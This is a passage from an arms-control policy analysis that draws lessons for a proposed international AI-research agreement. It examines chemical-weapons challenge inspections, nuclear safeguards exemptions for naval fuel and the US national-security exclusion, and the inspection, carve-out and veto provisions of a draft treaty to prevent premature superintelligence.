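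The British broadly concluded that inspectors could learn enough to settle a suspicion about chemical weapons without seeing everything, even at very sensitive sites, provided the staff had prepared. The techniques they practised, such as shrouding and random selection, reappear in the final annex. The trials helped persuade governments that they could accept a treaty with no right of refusal.

American agencies also tested the idea at military and nuclear weapons sites. In 1990 the Defense Department set up the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program to teach managers of sensitive sites how to receive foreign inspectors, and it continued this work after the convention opened for signature in 1993. Britain's Ministry of Defence has also kept rehearsing inspections, and the OPCW has run exercises with member states that volunteered as hosts.

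Shrouds do not address the danger that inspectors could learn secrets from soil and water samples. Kathleen Bailey, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told senators during the debate on ratification that researchers in an American experiment had collected such samples near plants that made rocket propellant, without entering the plants. Using standard laboratory instruments, the researchers then found classified details of the propellant's composition and of how the plants made it. Part X permits this kind of sampling outside a perimeter.

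Technical and legal remedies were available. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote software for the convention's inspectors that can search such an instrument's output for listed chemicals without displaying what else is in the sample. That meets the objection if the host trusts the software and the sample stays where the host can watch it, because a laboratory abroad could run the full analysis again.

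The trials have an important limitation as evidence because inspectors and hosts usually worked for the same government or for close allies, and most of the sites had no violations to find. The trials were therefore a much better test of whether an honest host could protect its secrets than of whether a dishonest one would get caught. Parties to an AI research agreement could correct this with little extra work by hiding a simulated violation at some of the trial sites and counting how often inspectors find it.

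### How American law brings back a right of refusal

The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, with 28 conditions. One required the president to certify that no sample taken in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. Another required officials to obtain a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, before a challenge inspection of a site whose owner does not consent. Paragraph 41 of Part X provides a basis for the warrant because it refers to constitutional rules on searches. The ban on exporting samples is harder to reconcile with the OPCW's system of sending disputed samples to designated laboratories in several countries.

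Congress went further in the implementing law of 1998. Under section 307, the president may deny a request to inspect any facility if an inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The clause applies to routine inspections as well as challenge inspections. The president need not offer the inspectors anything in exchange, and the word "may" means that a possible threat is enough.

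Section 307 does not change the United States' obligations under international law. Article IX obliges each party to permit a challenge inspection, the convention forbids reservations to its articles, and under the general law of treaties a state cannot use its own legislation to justify a breach. A president who used section 307 to refuse a valid request would therefore break the convention, even though the refusal would be lawful under US law. There is no public record of a president doing so. Defenders of the clause can argue that any president would refuse in a real emergency, even without the statute.

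Critics such as Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist on chemical weapons, thought that the example would do more damage than the clause. They usually cite India, whose implementing Act of 2000 followed with similar limits. A government that restricts inspections at home also has little standing to object when another does the same. No international body had to approve any of these changes, and national parliaments could similarly undo much of a strict inspection clause in an AI agreement. Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring each state to submit its implementing law for review before it receives any benefit from the agreement.

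### Almost thirty years without a challenge

No challenge inspection had taken place by the end of November 2026, and there is no public record of any state requesting one since the convention took effect in April 1997. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, called the mechanism the convention's most significant aspect. The organisation still maintains it. In 2003, member states asked the inspectors to stay ready and report any problems, and the Director-General was still reporting to the Council under that request in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

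The most likely case for a challenge inspection in 2026 was Sudan, whose army is accused of dropping chlorine bombs during the civil war. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan’s Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) called on all parties to support an investigation, including by challenge inspection. The United States imposed sanctions, and in July 2026 its delegation in The Hague demanded immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). The demand was addressed to Sudan and was not a request under paragraph 8 of Article IX, which Sudan would have had no right to refuse.

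Other governments have used a milder part of the same article. The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026) reported in September that the OPCW had confirmed that several countries had formally asked Sudan for clarification. On 24 November the Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said she was disappointed that Sudan had still not supplied enough detail, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026). Sudan denies using chemical weapons.

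Sudan's accusers disagree on what it should do. The American delegation had rejected Sudan's own committee of inquiry as a substitute for independent verification. In November, the *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* from Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero again called on Sudan to complete a credible national investigation and share the findings. Any one state can request a challenge inspection, so this disagreement cannot explain why none has requested one.

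### Testing the explanations on Syria

People usually offer three reasons why states don't request inspections. An accuser that is wrong will be embarrassed and may have to pay for the inspection, the accused may retaliate by demanding an inspection in return, and there are easier ways to get the facts. Syria is the best test of these reasons because the accusations were grave, the accusers were powerful and the dispute lasted more than a decade.

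Syria joined the convention in 2013 under international pressure and declared a weapons programme, which the OPCW was thought to have eliminated by 2016. OPCW investigations later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times from 2014 onwards, as SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, recounts. In April 2018, after a suspected chemical attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2019 article in the *Journal of National Security Law & Policy*, argues that the coalition should have used Article IX of the convention instead of force.

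Fear of making a false accusation explains little here, because the three governments had already accused Syria in public and were confident enough to bomb it. A more plausible explanation is fear that inspectors would find nothing even if the accusation was true. One of the targets in April 2018 was a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited it twice in 2017, under a special Council decision, and after the second visit they reported no listed chemicals in their samples and no activity that conflicted with the convention. Whether the site was clean or the inspectors had missed something, another visit might have given the Syrian government a second favourable report.

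The evidence that fear of retaliation deters challenge inspections is indirect. Syria or its ally Russia could have responded to one by demanding an inspection of an American or British base. But a government prepared to risk a military response from Russia is unlikely to have feared inspectors, especially if it had spent years rehearsing for them. States do retaliate against formal questions, which are a milder step than an inspection. In October 2021, 45 states used Article IX to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and within days Russia sent questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. It is reasonable to expect the same response to a challenge inspection, but this does not show that the expectation stopped any state from requesting one in Syria.

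The explanation that other channels were available best fits the Syrian record, at least in the early years. When Syria joined, the Executive Council decided that inspectors could visit any site that a member state identified as part of Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. This came close to a challenge inspection without the formal accusation. The OPCW also created a team to check Syria's declaration and a mission to establish whether chemical attacks had taken place. From 2018 another team identified those responsible. A formal challenge would therefore have added little to the inspectors' legal powers.

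A challenge inspection might still have added political pressure, because the other channels eventually stalled. By late 2023, the team checking the declaration had not held a round of consultations in Syria for more than two and a half years, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*. Britain told the Security Council that the inspectors were entitled to unfettered access but had received only limited visits. In 2025, after 11 years, 19 of the 26 questions the OPCW had raised about the declaration were still open, according to the United Nations' *International Support Key to Fully Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. A challenge would have set a deadline of 108 hours, and Syria's friends on the OPCW's Executive Council would have needed 31 votes to stop it. In the Security Council, by contrast, Russia's veto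 alone ended a joint UN–OPCW investigation in November 2017.

However, a deadline does not guarantee that inspectors can safely enter a war zone. After the Douma attack, OPCW investigators reached Damascus on 14 April 2018 but did not enter Douma until 21 April, partly because a UN security team had come under fire there. Syria could have cited the same danger to delay a challenge inspection, and the Council would then have had to decide whether that was the real reason.

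Inspectors' findings since President Assad fell in December 2024 bear on both arguments. Syria had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In November 2025 and January 2026 alone, teams visited eight undeclared locations with Syrian officials, the OPCW (2026) reported. In May 2026 they found dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, its first such verification in Syria since 2014, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*.

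So there was something to find while no government used its right to demand an inspection. But a challenge inspection is a good way to resolve a suspicion about one building and a poor way to search a country, because the accuser has to name a site, with coordinates if possible. A government facing a hundred candidate sites could easily have chosen the wrong one. The new Syrian authorities made the discoveries possible by handing over documents, helping the inspectors to interview witnesses and opening places that had been closed to them.

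The Sudan case suggests a fourth reason why governments hold back from requesting inspections. A request must include the information behind the accusation, and a government that relied on intercepted messages or an agent may not want to reveal how it knows. Human Rights Watch had to urge the United States to publish the evidence for its sanctions. If protecting sources is part of the explanation, it would apply strongly to AI, where evidence about a secret project would probably come from an intelligence service or from someone inside the laboratory.

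### Deterrent or dead letter

One can read the absence of challenge inspections as a success, since a deterrent that works seldom has to be used. A state planning a forbidden programme has to assume that inspectors could arrive at any of its buildings within days, and must either design the programme around that risk or give it up. If the treaty exempted military bases, the state could rely on hiding the programme there permanently. The right to request an inspection has also not lapsed through disuse, and any party could exercise it tomorrow.

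But the same record would exist if the power deterred nobody. Failures of deterrence sometimes come to light, as in Syria, whose government kept chemical weapons for years while almost every other state had the right to demand an inspection. The convention may have deterred more cautious governments, but successful deterrence leaves no trace, so no public evidence shows how many.

Those who think the power has lapsed in practice argue that disuse makes it harder to invoke. Each time governments face a serious allegation and choose another method, a challenge inspection looks more extreme, and the first state to request one will have to explain why this case is worse than Syria. The OPCW's inspectors can train for a challenge inspection but have never carried one out against a host that wanted them to fail. A state facing the first request could also cite section 307 of the American law as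 a precedent for refusing.

The evidence supports a position between these two, but closer to the pessimistic one. The right probably still complicates the plans of a government that cares about its reputation, but it did not restrain one that had stopped caring. Governments also have less reason to fear it the longer it goes unused.

Part of the trouble may be that a challenge inspection can only begin with an accusation. Under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year without alleging anything, and together they carried out more than 300 before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Those visits went only to declared sites. The drafters of an AI agreement could combine the two models by giving each party a small annual quota of visits to undeclared sites, with managed access and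 no need to state a suspicion. Governments would then use the procedure often enough to know whether it worked, and a request would no longer amount to a public charge. The drawback is that every party, including those complying with the agreement, would have to open some of its secret buildings every year.

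## Nuclear safeguards: submarine fuel and the American national-security exclusion

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors into military sites on negotiated terms, while nuclear safeguards agreements let states limit or refuse inspections in some cases. A country without nuclear weapons can take uranium out of routine inspection to power a submarine, and the United States can keep inspectors away from any activity it considers directly significant to its national security.

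Safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five states with nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and every other member has promised not to acquire them. Those other members report their stocks of uranium and plutonium to the IAEA, whose inspectors verify the reports by weighing, sampling and counting the material, and install seals and cameras. The IAEA's model agreement applies to material "in all peaceful nuclear activities". Running a military submarine on nuclear power is not a peaceful activity, but the treaty does not forbid it because the reactor is not a weapon.

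### The conditions in paragraph 14

The gap was deliberate. The VCDNP (2023), a Vienna research centre on disarmament, explains that the NPT bans explosive military uses of nuclear material but not other military uses, so the committee that negotiated the model agreement had to provide for the latter. It did so in paragraph 14, which most countries' agreements repeat as Article 14.

A state that wants to use the provision must first tell the IAEA about the activity and declare that the material will not go into nuclear weapons or other explosives while it is outside safeguards. It must also confirm that the activity does not break an earlier promise, such as one to a foreign supplier, to use the material only for peaceful purposes.

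The state and the IAEA then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. Safeguards are suspended only while the material is in the military activity and resume when it returns to peaceful use. If the reactor carries enough fuel for the submarine's whole life, the suspension could last more than thirty years.

While the material is withdrawn from safeguards, the state must keep the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition, and of any exports. The IAEA's consent covers only timing, procedure and reporting. It may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity", so the agency cannot object that a submarine is unnecessary or ask for the design of its reactor.

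Paragraph 14 exempts a state's uranium from ordinary safeguards only once the state has an arrangement with the IAEA. The defence exemption in the EU's AI Act, by contrast, needs no one's consent. Mayhew also points out in *Naval nuclear propulsion and IAEA safeguards* that other verification measures would replace the routine ones. However, paragraph 14 does not list those measures, and it requires the IAEA to give its agreement as promptly as possible.

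It also leaves open where the military activity begins. On a narrow reading, uranium is exempt from safeguards only while it is inside the submarine. On a broad reading, the exemption could start at a navy's fuel factory, or even its enrichment plant, and continue while the spent fuel sits in a naval store. The broad reading would remove routine inspection from the steps at which a state could most easily divert uranium.

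### The uranium in one submarine

The IAEA measures risk in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, a significant quantity is 25 kg of that isotope.

Navies do not publish how much uranium their reactors hold. The physicist Sébastien Philippe estimated in 2021 that six to twelve submarines for Australia would need three to six tonnes of highly enriched uranium, or about 500 kg each. American and British naval fuel is around 93% uranium-235, so each reactor would contain about 465 kg of that isotope, or between 18 and 19 significant quantities. Australia's planned fleet of eight would carry nearly 150 significant quantities.

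When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That stock contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, a little over half of what one of these submarines would carry. Iran's uranium was more dangerous in its existing form, because centrifuges could enrich it further, whereas anyone who wanted to use naval fuel in a bomb would first have to cut it out of a reactor and process it chemically.

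These figures also show how much safeguards depend on accurate reporting. Suppose a state makes its own weapon-grade naval fuel and tells the IAEA that a reactor contains 490 kg of uranium-235 when it contains 465 kg. The state has overstated the amount by just over 5%, and the missing 25 kg is a significant quantity. To detect this, inspectors would need to measure the fuel, but navies keep its composition and layout highly secret. Low-enriched fuel makes such cheating harder because a significant quantity is then 75 kg of uranium-235. A state whose reactor held 400 kg would have to overstate the contents by almost a fifth, and would still need to enrich the diverted uranium further.

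### Australia and Brazil in late 2026

No state has yet concluded an Article 14 arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Canada planned a nuclear-powered fleet in 1987 and dropped the idea two years later. Australia and Brazil have gone further, and both are still negotiating.

Australia's programme comes from AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. Australia plans to buy at least three American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s and to launch its own in the early 2040s. Technical consultations with the IAEA began in May 2023. According to the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna's *Combined Statements of the Australia, the US, and the UK on AUKUS* (2025), the topics include how long the arrangement will last, when ordinary safeguards will resume, and what notice and checks will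 come before fuel enters the arrangement.

By June 2026 the talks had reached the accounting arrangements for new facilities, and inspectors had visited relevant sites and taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. *Agenda item 11* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna, gave no date for finishing the talks. The delay does not yet matter much, because the partners' agreement, in force since January 2025, bars Britain and the United States from transferring any nuclear fuel until the talks produce an arrangement.

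Brazil's agreement, which Argentina and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspection body also signed, has its own version of the clause. Article 13 provides for "special procedures" rather than the non-application of safeguards, and it names submarines and prototypes. Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it had decided to start discussions. It submitted a proposal in May 2022, preliminary talks began the next day, and the IAEA presented its own concept later that year. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reports that inspectors have been checking the design of a land-based prototype reactor, and that in September 2024 they tested a procedure for these checks that would not expose secrets. The checks can therefore begin long before a submarine exists, when access is easier.

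A year later, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2025), from Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna, noted that the two sides had accelerated their technical discussions. Money may be a greater obstacle than law. President Lula acknowledged during his 2026 election campaign that budget cuts were hampering the project, under way since 2007, according to RTP's *Lula da Silva defende enriquecimento de urânio no Brasil para fins pacíficos*. In the same speech, at a naval complex, he presented the submarine as a way to develop uranium enrichment for peaceful purposes and for export. Brazil is entitled to do both, but his remarks illustrate how a naval programme can justify an enrichment industry that would otherwise attract more suspicion.

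### The precedent

The main objection to AUKUS is that a first arrangement could set a precedent that other states might use. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, gave an early warning of this, as PINA's *IAEA chief* (2021) reported. Critics usually have Iran in mind. Its safeguards agreement has been in force since May 1974, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, and contains the same Article 14. In 2018 Iran told the IAEA that it had decided to build naval reactors at some point. A government in that position could enrich uranium to a high level, describe it as submarine fuel and ask for terms like Australia's.

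The AUKUS partners respond that Britain and the United States will deliver the fuel in complete, welded power units that need no refuelling during a submarine's life, and that Australia will not enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess it. They argue that removing the fuel would be complicated and highly visible and would disable the submarine, and that making a weapon would still require chemical plants that Australia does not have. They say the IAEA can verify the absence of such plants, partly through Australia's Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. In 2025 Britain's ambassador rejected the word "loophole" and said that no nuclear material would leave IAEA oversight.

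This account is persuasive for Australia. The two suppliers would know what was in each unit, so the 5% deception described above would need their help, and a country that wanted a bomb would be unlikely to choose such a conspicuous route. But this reassurance depends on facts about Australia, so it does not answer the precedent argument. Other countries have the same legal right, and very few of these safeguards would come with the next applicant. Brazil will make its own fuel and has never accepted an Additional Protocol. Iran has its own enrichment technology and stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

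A strict first arrangement could still help, because the IAEA could cite it and ask later applicants why they wanted less. In an IAEA (2023) statement on AUKUS, Grossi said the agency must ensure that the project creates no proliferation risk. But the Australian ambassador told the same 2025 meeting that her government did not intend to create or impose a model arrangement for others, which weakens the case for Australia as a benchmark. The partners' own agreement also bars them from sharing classified propulsion information with anyone else, including the IAEA, though they insist that the agency will get what it needs by other means.

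An earlier article in InDepthNews argued that the Australian and Brazilian programmes might encourage South Korea and Japan to follow. In September 2026 Seoul formally asked to begin Article 14 consultations, The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reported, and the first technical meeting took place on 8 October. The request is consistent with the prediction but does not prove that AUKUS was the cause, since South Korean governments had wanted nuclear-powered submarines for decades. Seoul plans to make the reactors and fuel at home, using imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%. It would therefore have no welded units from abroad, but its uranium would be much further from weapon grade than Australia's.

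China objects to how these arrangements are made. On 18 November its ambassador told the IAEA's Board of Governors that the board and all member states, not only the IAEA's staff and Seoul, should decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The United States replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate. Britain had made the same case for AUKUS in September, calling claims that the board would be bypassed "categorically false" (*UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (FCDO, 2026)).

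China has an obvious interest in delaying submarines that would operate against its navy, but its procedural point has some merit because the first arrangements will affect every member. The IAEA has promised to send each finished text to its board "for appropriate action", which leaves unclear whether the board may reject the text or only take note of it. Thirteen of the 35 board seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024), so the countries most likely to use the exemption would be well placed to influence the board's decision.

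An AI agreement could copy paragraph 14 by letting a state withdraw chips from monitoring for defence work, provided that it reported how many. The rule would be weaker for chips than for uranium, because moving uranium from a submarine's reactor to a bomb leaves the submarine without power, while a chip used to guide drones can run AI experiments later the same day without making the reported total wrong. Restricted experiments can also need a smaller share of any plausible military stock than a bomb does. The small experiments that Scher describes need fewer than eight H100-equivalents each, so a defence ministry that withdrew 10,000 H100-equivalents could run at least 1,250 of them at once.

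### The exclusion in the American protocol

The five recognised weapon states do not need paragraph 14, because the NPT does not oblige them to accept safeguards. All five have nevertheless volunteered some inspection. In December 1967 President Johnson promised to open all nuclear activities in the United States to inspection, except those with direct national security significance. He was trying to win over countries such as West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspections would burden their civil nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while American competitors faced neither problem. Under the resulting agreement, in force since 1980, the United States lists eligible facilities and may remove them from the list, and the IAEA chooses which of the listed facilities to inspect.

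After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In response, the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it declare much more, including some research and manufacturing that involves no nuclear material, and admit inspectors at short notice, usually 24 hours. The United States signed its version in 1998 and brought it into force in January 2009.

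Article 1 of the American protocol contains the national-security exclusion. The United States applies the whole protocol except where this would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or to places or information associated with them. The US government alone decides when the exclusion applies. It need not give the IAEA reasons, and no board or court can overrule it. The words "associated with" broaden the exclusion, since an ordinary office or a supplier's workshop may have some connection with a weapons laboratory.

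The same article gives the United States a separate right to use managed access, as in the chemical treaty. Every state with an Additional Protocol may manage access to protect, for example, commercial secrets, but must still allow the IAEA to obtain credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear activity. The United States can also invoke the exclusion to refuse entry, so its officials can choose whether to admit inspectors with the equipment shrouded or keep them out, depending on which is more convenient.

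The exclusion resembles section 307 of the American chemical weapons law. However, using section 307 to refuse a valid inspection request would breach the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas a president who invoked the nuclear exclusion would be using a right that the IAEA accepted in the protocol. Other states could object only to the government's judgement.

The national-security exclusion should be judged together with the commitment it limits. The United States accepted the entire Model Additional Protocol, subject to that exclusion. The other four nuclear-weapon states accepted much narrower protocols, which mostly cover their nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. Even with the exclusion, the American protocol quite possibly opens more to inspectors than China's, which has no exclusion.

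### What voluntary inspection is worth

Voluntary safeguards provide no evidence that a weapon state is not making bombs, because the state is allowed to make them. Accounting for every gram of nuclear material at an American civil power station tells an inspector little about American intentions. For this reason, and because its money is limited, the IAEA spends most of its effort in countries where a diversion would break the treaty. In recent years it has selected very little in the United States for inspection beyond a store of surplus plutonium at Savannah River in South Carolina.

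Other states did gain something. West Germany and Japan joined the NPT in the 1970s with an American promise that they would not carry the burden alone, although their alliances with Washington probably mattered more. Britain and the United States let the IAEA develop its methods at advanced plants. The same concern over commercial fairness survives in the protocol that the UK government (2018) negotiated for the period after it left the EU's nuclear body, which restates the IAEA's obligation to avoid hampering Britain's economic and technological development.

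Weapon states may contribute most by reporting on other countries. In March 2024, press accounts of a French presidential visit to Brazil suggested that France would keep helping with Brazil's submarine. The IAEA wrote to France in May, citing France's reporting duties under its Additional Protocol. France replied in October that its cooperation had begun in 2008 and concerned the submarine's non-nuclear parts, and it promised to report anything it was legally obliged to. The IAEA thus obtained information relevant to Brazil, whose programme it needs to check, without sending inspectors to a French military site.

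American officials also hoped that reluctant countries would find it harder to refuse the new protocol once the United States had accepted it. Such influence is difficult to demonstrate. More than 80 states already had protocols in force when the American one took effect, and Brazil, the holdout that matters most for naval fuel, still has none.

The exclusion does little damage to the NPT because the sites it hides contain work that the treaty permits the United States to do. An agreement restricting AI research would mainly restrict the United States and China, so the same exclusion could hide prohibited work. If each could exclude whatever it alone judged significant to national security, the excluded laboratories would be the ones the other government most wanted to see. Wasil and colleagues expect states to accept transparency roughly in proportion to the danger they perceive. If they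 are right, a government frightened enough of automated AI research might agree to share control over the exclusion, for instance by letting a joint body review each use of it. None of the five weapon states has accepted such a review for its nuclear sites.

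## A draft treaty on superintelligence: sensitive data centres, carve-outs and vetoes

The most detailed attempt to write joint control of this kind into an AI agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work towards superintelligence until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by four of the institute's researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), contains fifteen draft articles with notes on the reasoning behind them. The researchers concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the agreement and that many of its numbers are guesses.

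The draft has no national-security exemption and applies the same rules to military and company computers. A state that wants to continue restricted research lawfully would have to use the powers that the draft gives to officials and to the two governments overseeing them.

The United States and China are the first members of the draft treaty's Executive Council, which other states may join later. The Council can initiate action only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General does the daily work, and any Council member can veto its decisions.

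The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The limit for further training of existing models is 10^23 FLOP. Only runs above 10^22 FLOP need advance approval. States must keep every chip cluster with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, where the technical body coordinates monitoring.

### Military data centres

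Article VII obliges states to accept continuous on-site verification of the chips in these facilities. The methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors and devices on the chips. Paragraph 5 lets the technical body vary these methods by site, depending on how likely the owner is to run AI there and how sensitive the site is for national security. A more sensitive site might have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during their visits.

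In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. Some of these centres exceed 16 H100-equivalents although their work has nothing to do with AI. They present paragraph 5 as a compromise, and add that someone would still have to verify that no dangerous AI work is happening at these sites.

Article VII(5) therefore changes how sensitive data centres are checked but still requires the checks, whereas the American nuclear exclusion can keep inspectors out entirely. But the article's two criteria, sensitivity and the likelihood of training AI, can conflict. A cluster that a navy uses to forecast the weather is sensitive but unlikely to train AI, so light checks make sense. A cluster where an air force trains software for drones is sensitive and certain to train AI, and the draft does not specify which criterion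 takes priority.

Under paragraph 3 of the same article, if the technical body finds that its methods cannot give sufficient assurance about some chips, the owner must switch them off, and someone must keep verifying that they stay off. A defence ministry that accepted too few checks would lose the use of its chips. This safeguard is strong on paper, but the United States could veto a decision to shut down an American military cluster, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. France or India would have no such protection unless they joined the Council.

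The United States and China would also have good reason to ask for the lightest possible checks, because Article X requires the technical body to give both governments everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. Each country's data would therefore reach the rival it worries about most, even though the draft's confidentiality rules protect it from most of the world. For example, a sensor reading from an American intelligence agency's data centre would reach Beijing.

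### Carve-outs above the training limit

Article IV(4) lets the technical body authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity that the Director-General deems safe. A carve-out can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under the technical body's oversight, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The article sets no ceiling for the larger runs, no test of what is safe and no expiry date for carve-outs.

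Some provision of this kind is reasonable, since a flat ban would also stop useful models that nobody fears. But a model's intended use does not determine its abilities. Suppose a hospital group asks to train a medical model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit. So that it can understand doctors' notes, the model is trained on a vast quantity of ordinary text as well as scans, and it becomes a capable writer and programmer. Article VIII, on research, permits application-specific work only if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities, but Article IV(4) does not repeat this condition. Safety evaluations raise a similar problem because testing whether a user could bring out a dangerous skill may require training the model further on that skill.

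No government could exploit a carve-out alone. Any Council member can veto one, and both American and Chinese inspectors must give written approval at the training site for any run above 10^22 FLOP. The inspectors also verify that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.

The draft protects much less against the two governments acting together. Each could approve the other's oversized "medical" run, and the remaining parties would have no vote. The Council can also amend the treaty by its own consensus after circulating the proposal and its reasons, so the two governments could raise the limit for themselves over everyone else's objections.

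### Who decides what counts as restricted research

Article VIII restricts research only if it would "materially advance toward ASI" (superintelligence) or undermine verification. It lists better methods of training general-purpose models, training methods that escape monitoring or the thresholds, and advances in making or designing AI chips. An improved training method falls under the first item only if it would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" cut the computing a developer needs.

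These adverbs could let a laboratory make large gains through small steps. A technique that saves 10% of the computing is hardly dramatic, but ten such techniques in succession would reduce the requirement to about 35% of the original (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). That is close to the threefold annual reduction that Scher and colleagues cite as the historical trend, and interrupting that trend is a main purpose of the ban. The laboratory could describe each project as minor, and the draft has no rule for assessing their combined effect.

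The list also focuses on training. A developer can improve a finished model without changing its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by prompting it differently, giving it tools or having several copies check one another's work. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models expressly excludes prompting. The notes, however, would extend the ban to advances in inference (running a finished model), and they acknowledge that new prompting methods could make an old model much better on a critical test.

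A state that preferred the narrow reading would cite the list, and its critics would cite the article's opening words about advancing towards superintelligence. The disagreement would matter a great deal for automated AI research, because software that organises a thousand copies of an old model into a research team changes no parameters and so could fall outside the narrow reading.

The technical body's Research Controls division, where every party has a representative, classifies restricted research as controlled or banned. It also interprets these categories and can change them, including at the request of a researcher or company. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change them immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

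Suppose researchers publish a training method on 1 March that cuts the computing needed tenfold, and the Director-General bans follow-up work the next day. If firms in one Council member's territory are already profiting from the method, their government can withhold approval. The ban then lapses in early April, and the work returns to its status under the old wording. The same veto would stop a government from loosening the rules on its own, so it protects the existing text from changes in either direction, but that text is least reliable for methods that nobody had foreseen.

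Inspectors would not see most small experiments. Article IV(3) allows training runs below 10^22 FLOP without oversight, and clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents may stay outside the declared facilities. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, a cluster of 16 could finish an experiment of 10^21 FLOP, a typical size for many past innovations, in under 18 hours. Article IV(3) is better read as waiving only reporting and approval, with Article VIII still forbidding banned research at any scale, but a state might read it as permitting the experiment itself. On either reading, the other parties would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to detect such experiments.

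### Presuming the purpose of a large run

The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could prove that a half-finished training run is meant to create such an AI, and its owner would describe it as an ordinary product. So under Article II(2)(a), AI development that the technical body has not authorised, and that breaks the limits in Article IV, "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

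Under this presumption, a government could not defend a large training run, such as one of 10^25 FLOP, by saying the model was only for translating documents. The presumption also links a breach of the numerical limits to the draft's harshest remedy, because Article XII lets any party act against work aimed at superintelligence if it has credible evidence. Parties should normally try sanctions and similar pressure first, but they may go as far as sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The Council reviews such actions only afterwards, and the draft contains no procedure for rebutting the presumption.

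Like the chemical convention's purpose test, the presumption puts the burden on the owner, but it depends on the limits in Article IV, so it has no effect on small experiments. It also does not apply to authorised carve-outs, however large.

An operator could also avoid the limit on further training by splitting the work, because the draft does not specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. For example, 20 separate runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP on one old model would each be too small to need approval, but would total 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost twice the limit. Inspectors could argue that the 20 runs were a single run, or that the method is restricted research because its purpose is to evade the thresholds. An annex could settle the matter by specifying that all the training a model has received since the agreement began counts towards the limit.

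### An inspection that the inspected state can veto

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the chemical convention's, but they change the rule for starting one.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to stop an inspection | 31 of 41 Council members; accuser and accused may not vote | One Council member, which may be the accused |
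| Time for the Council to decide | 12 hours | No limit |
| Deadline for access | 108 hours after the inspectors land | 24 hours after the Council's decision |
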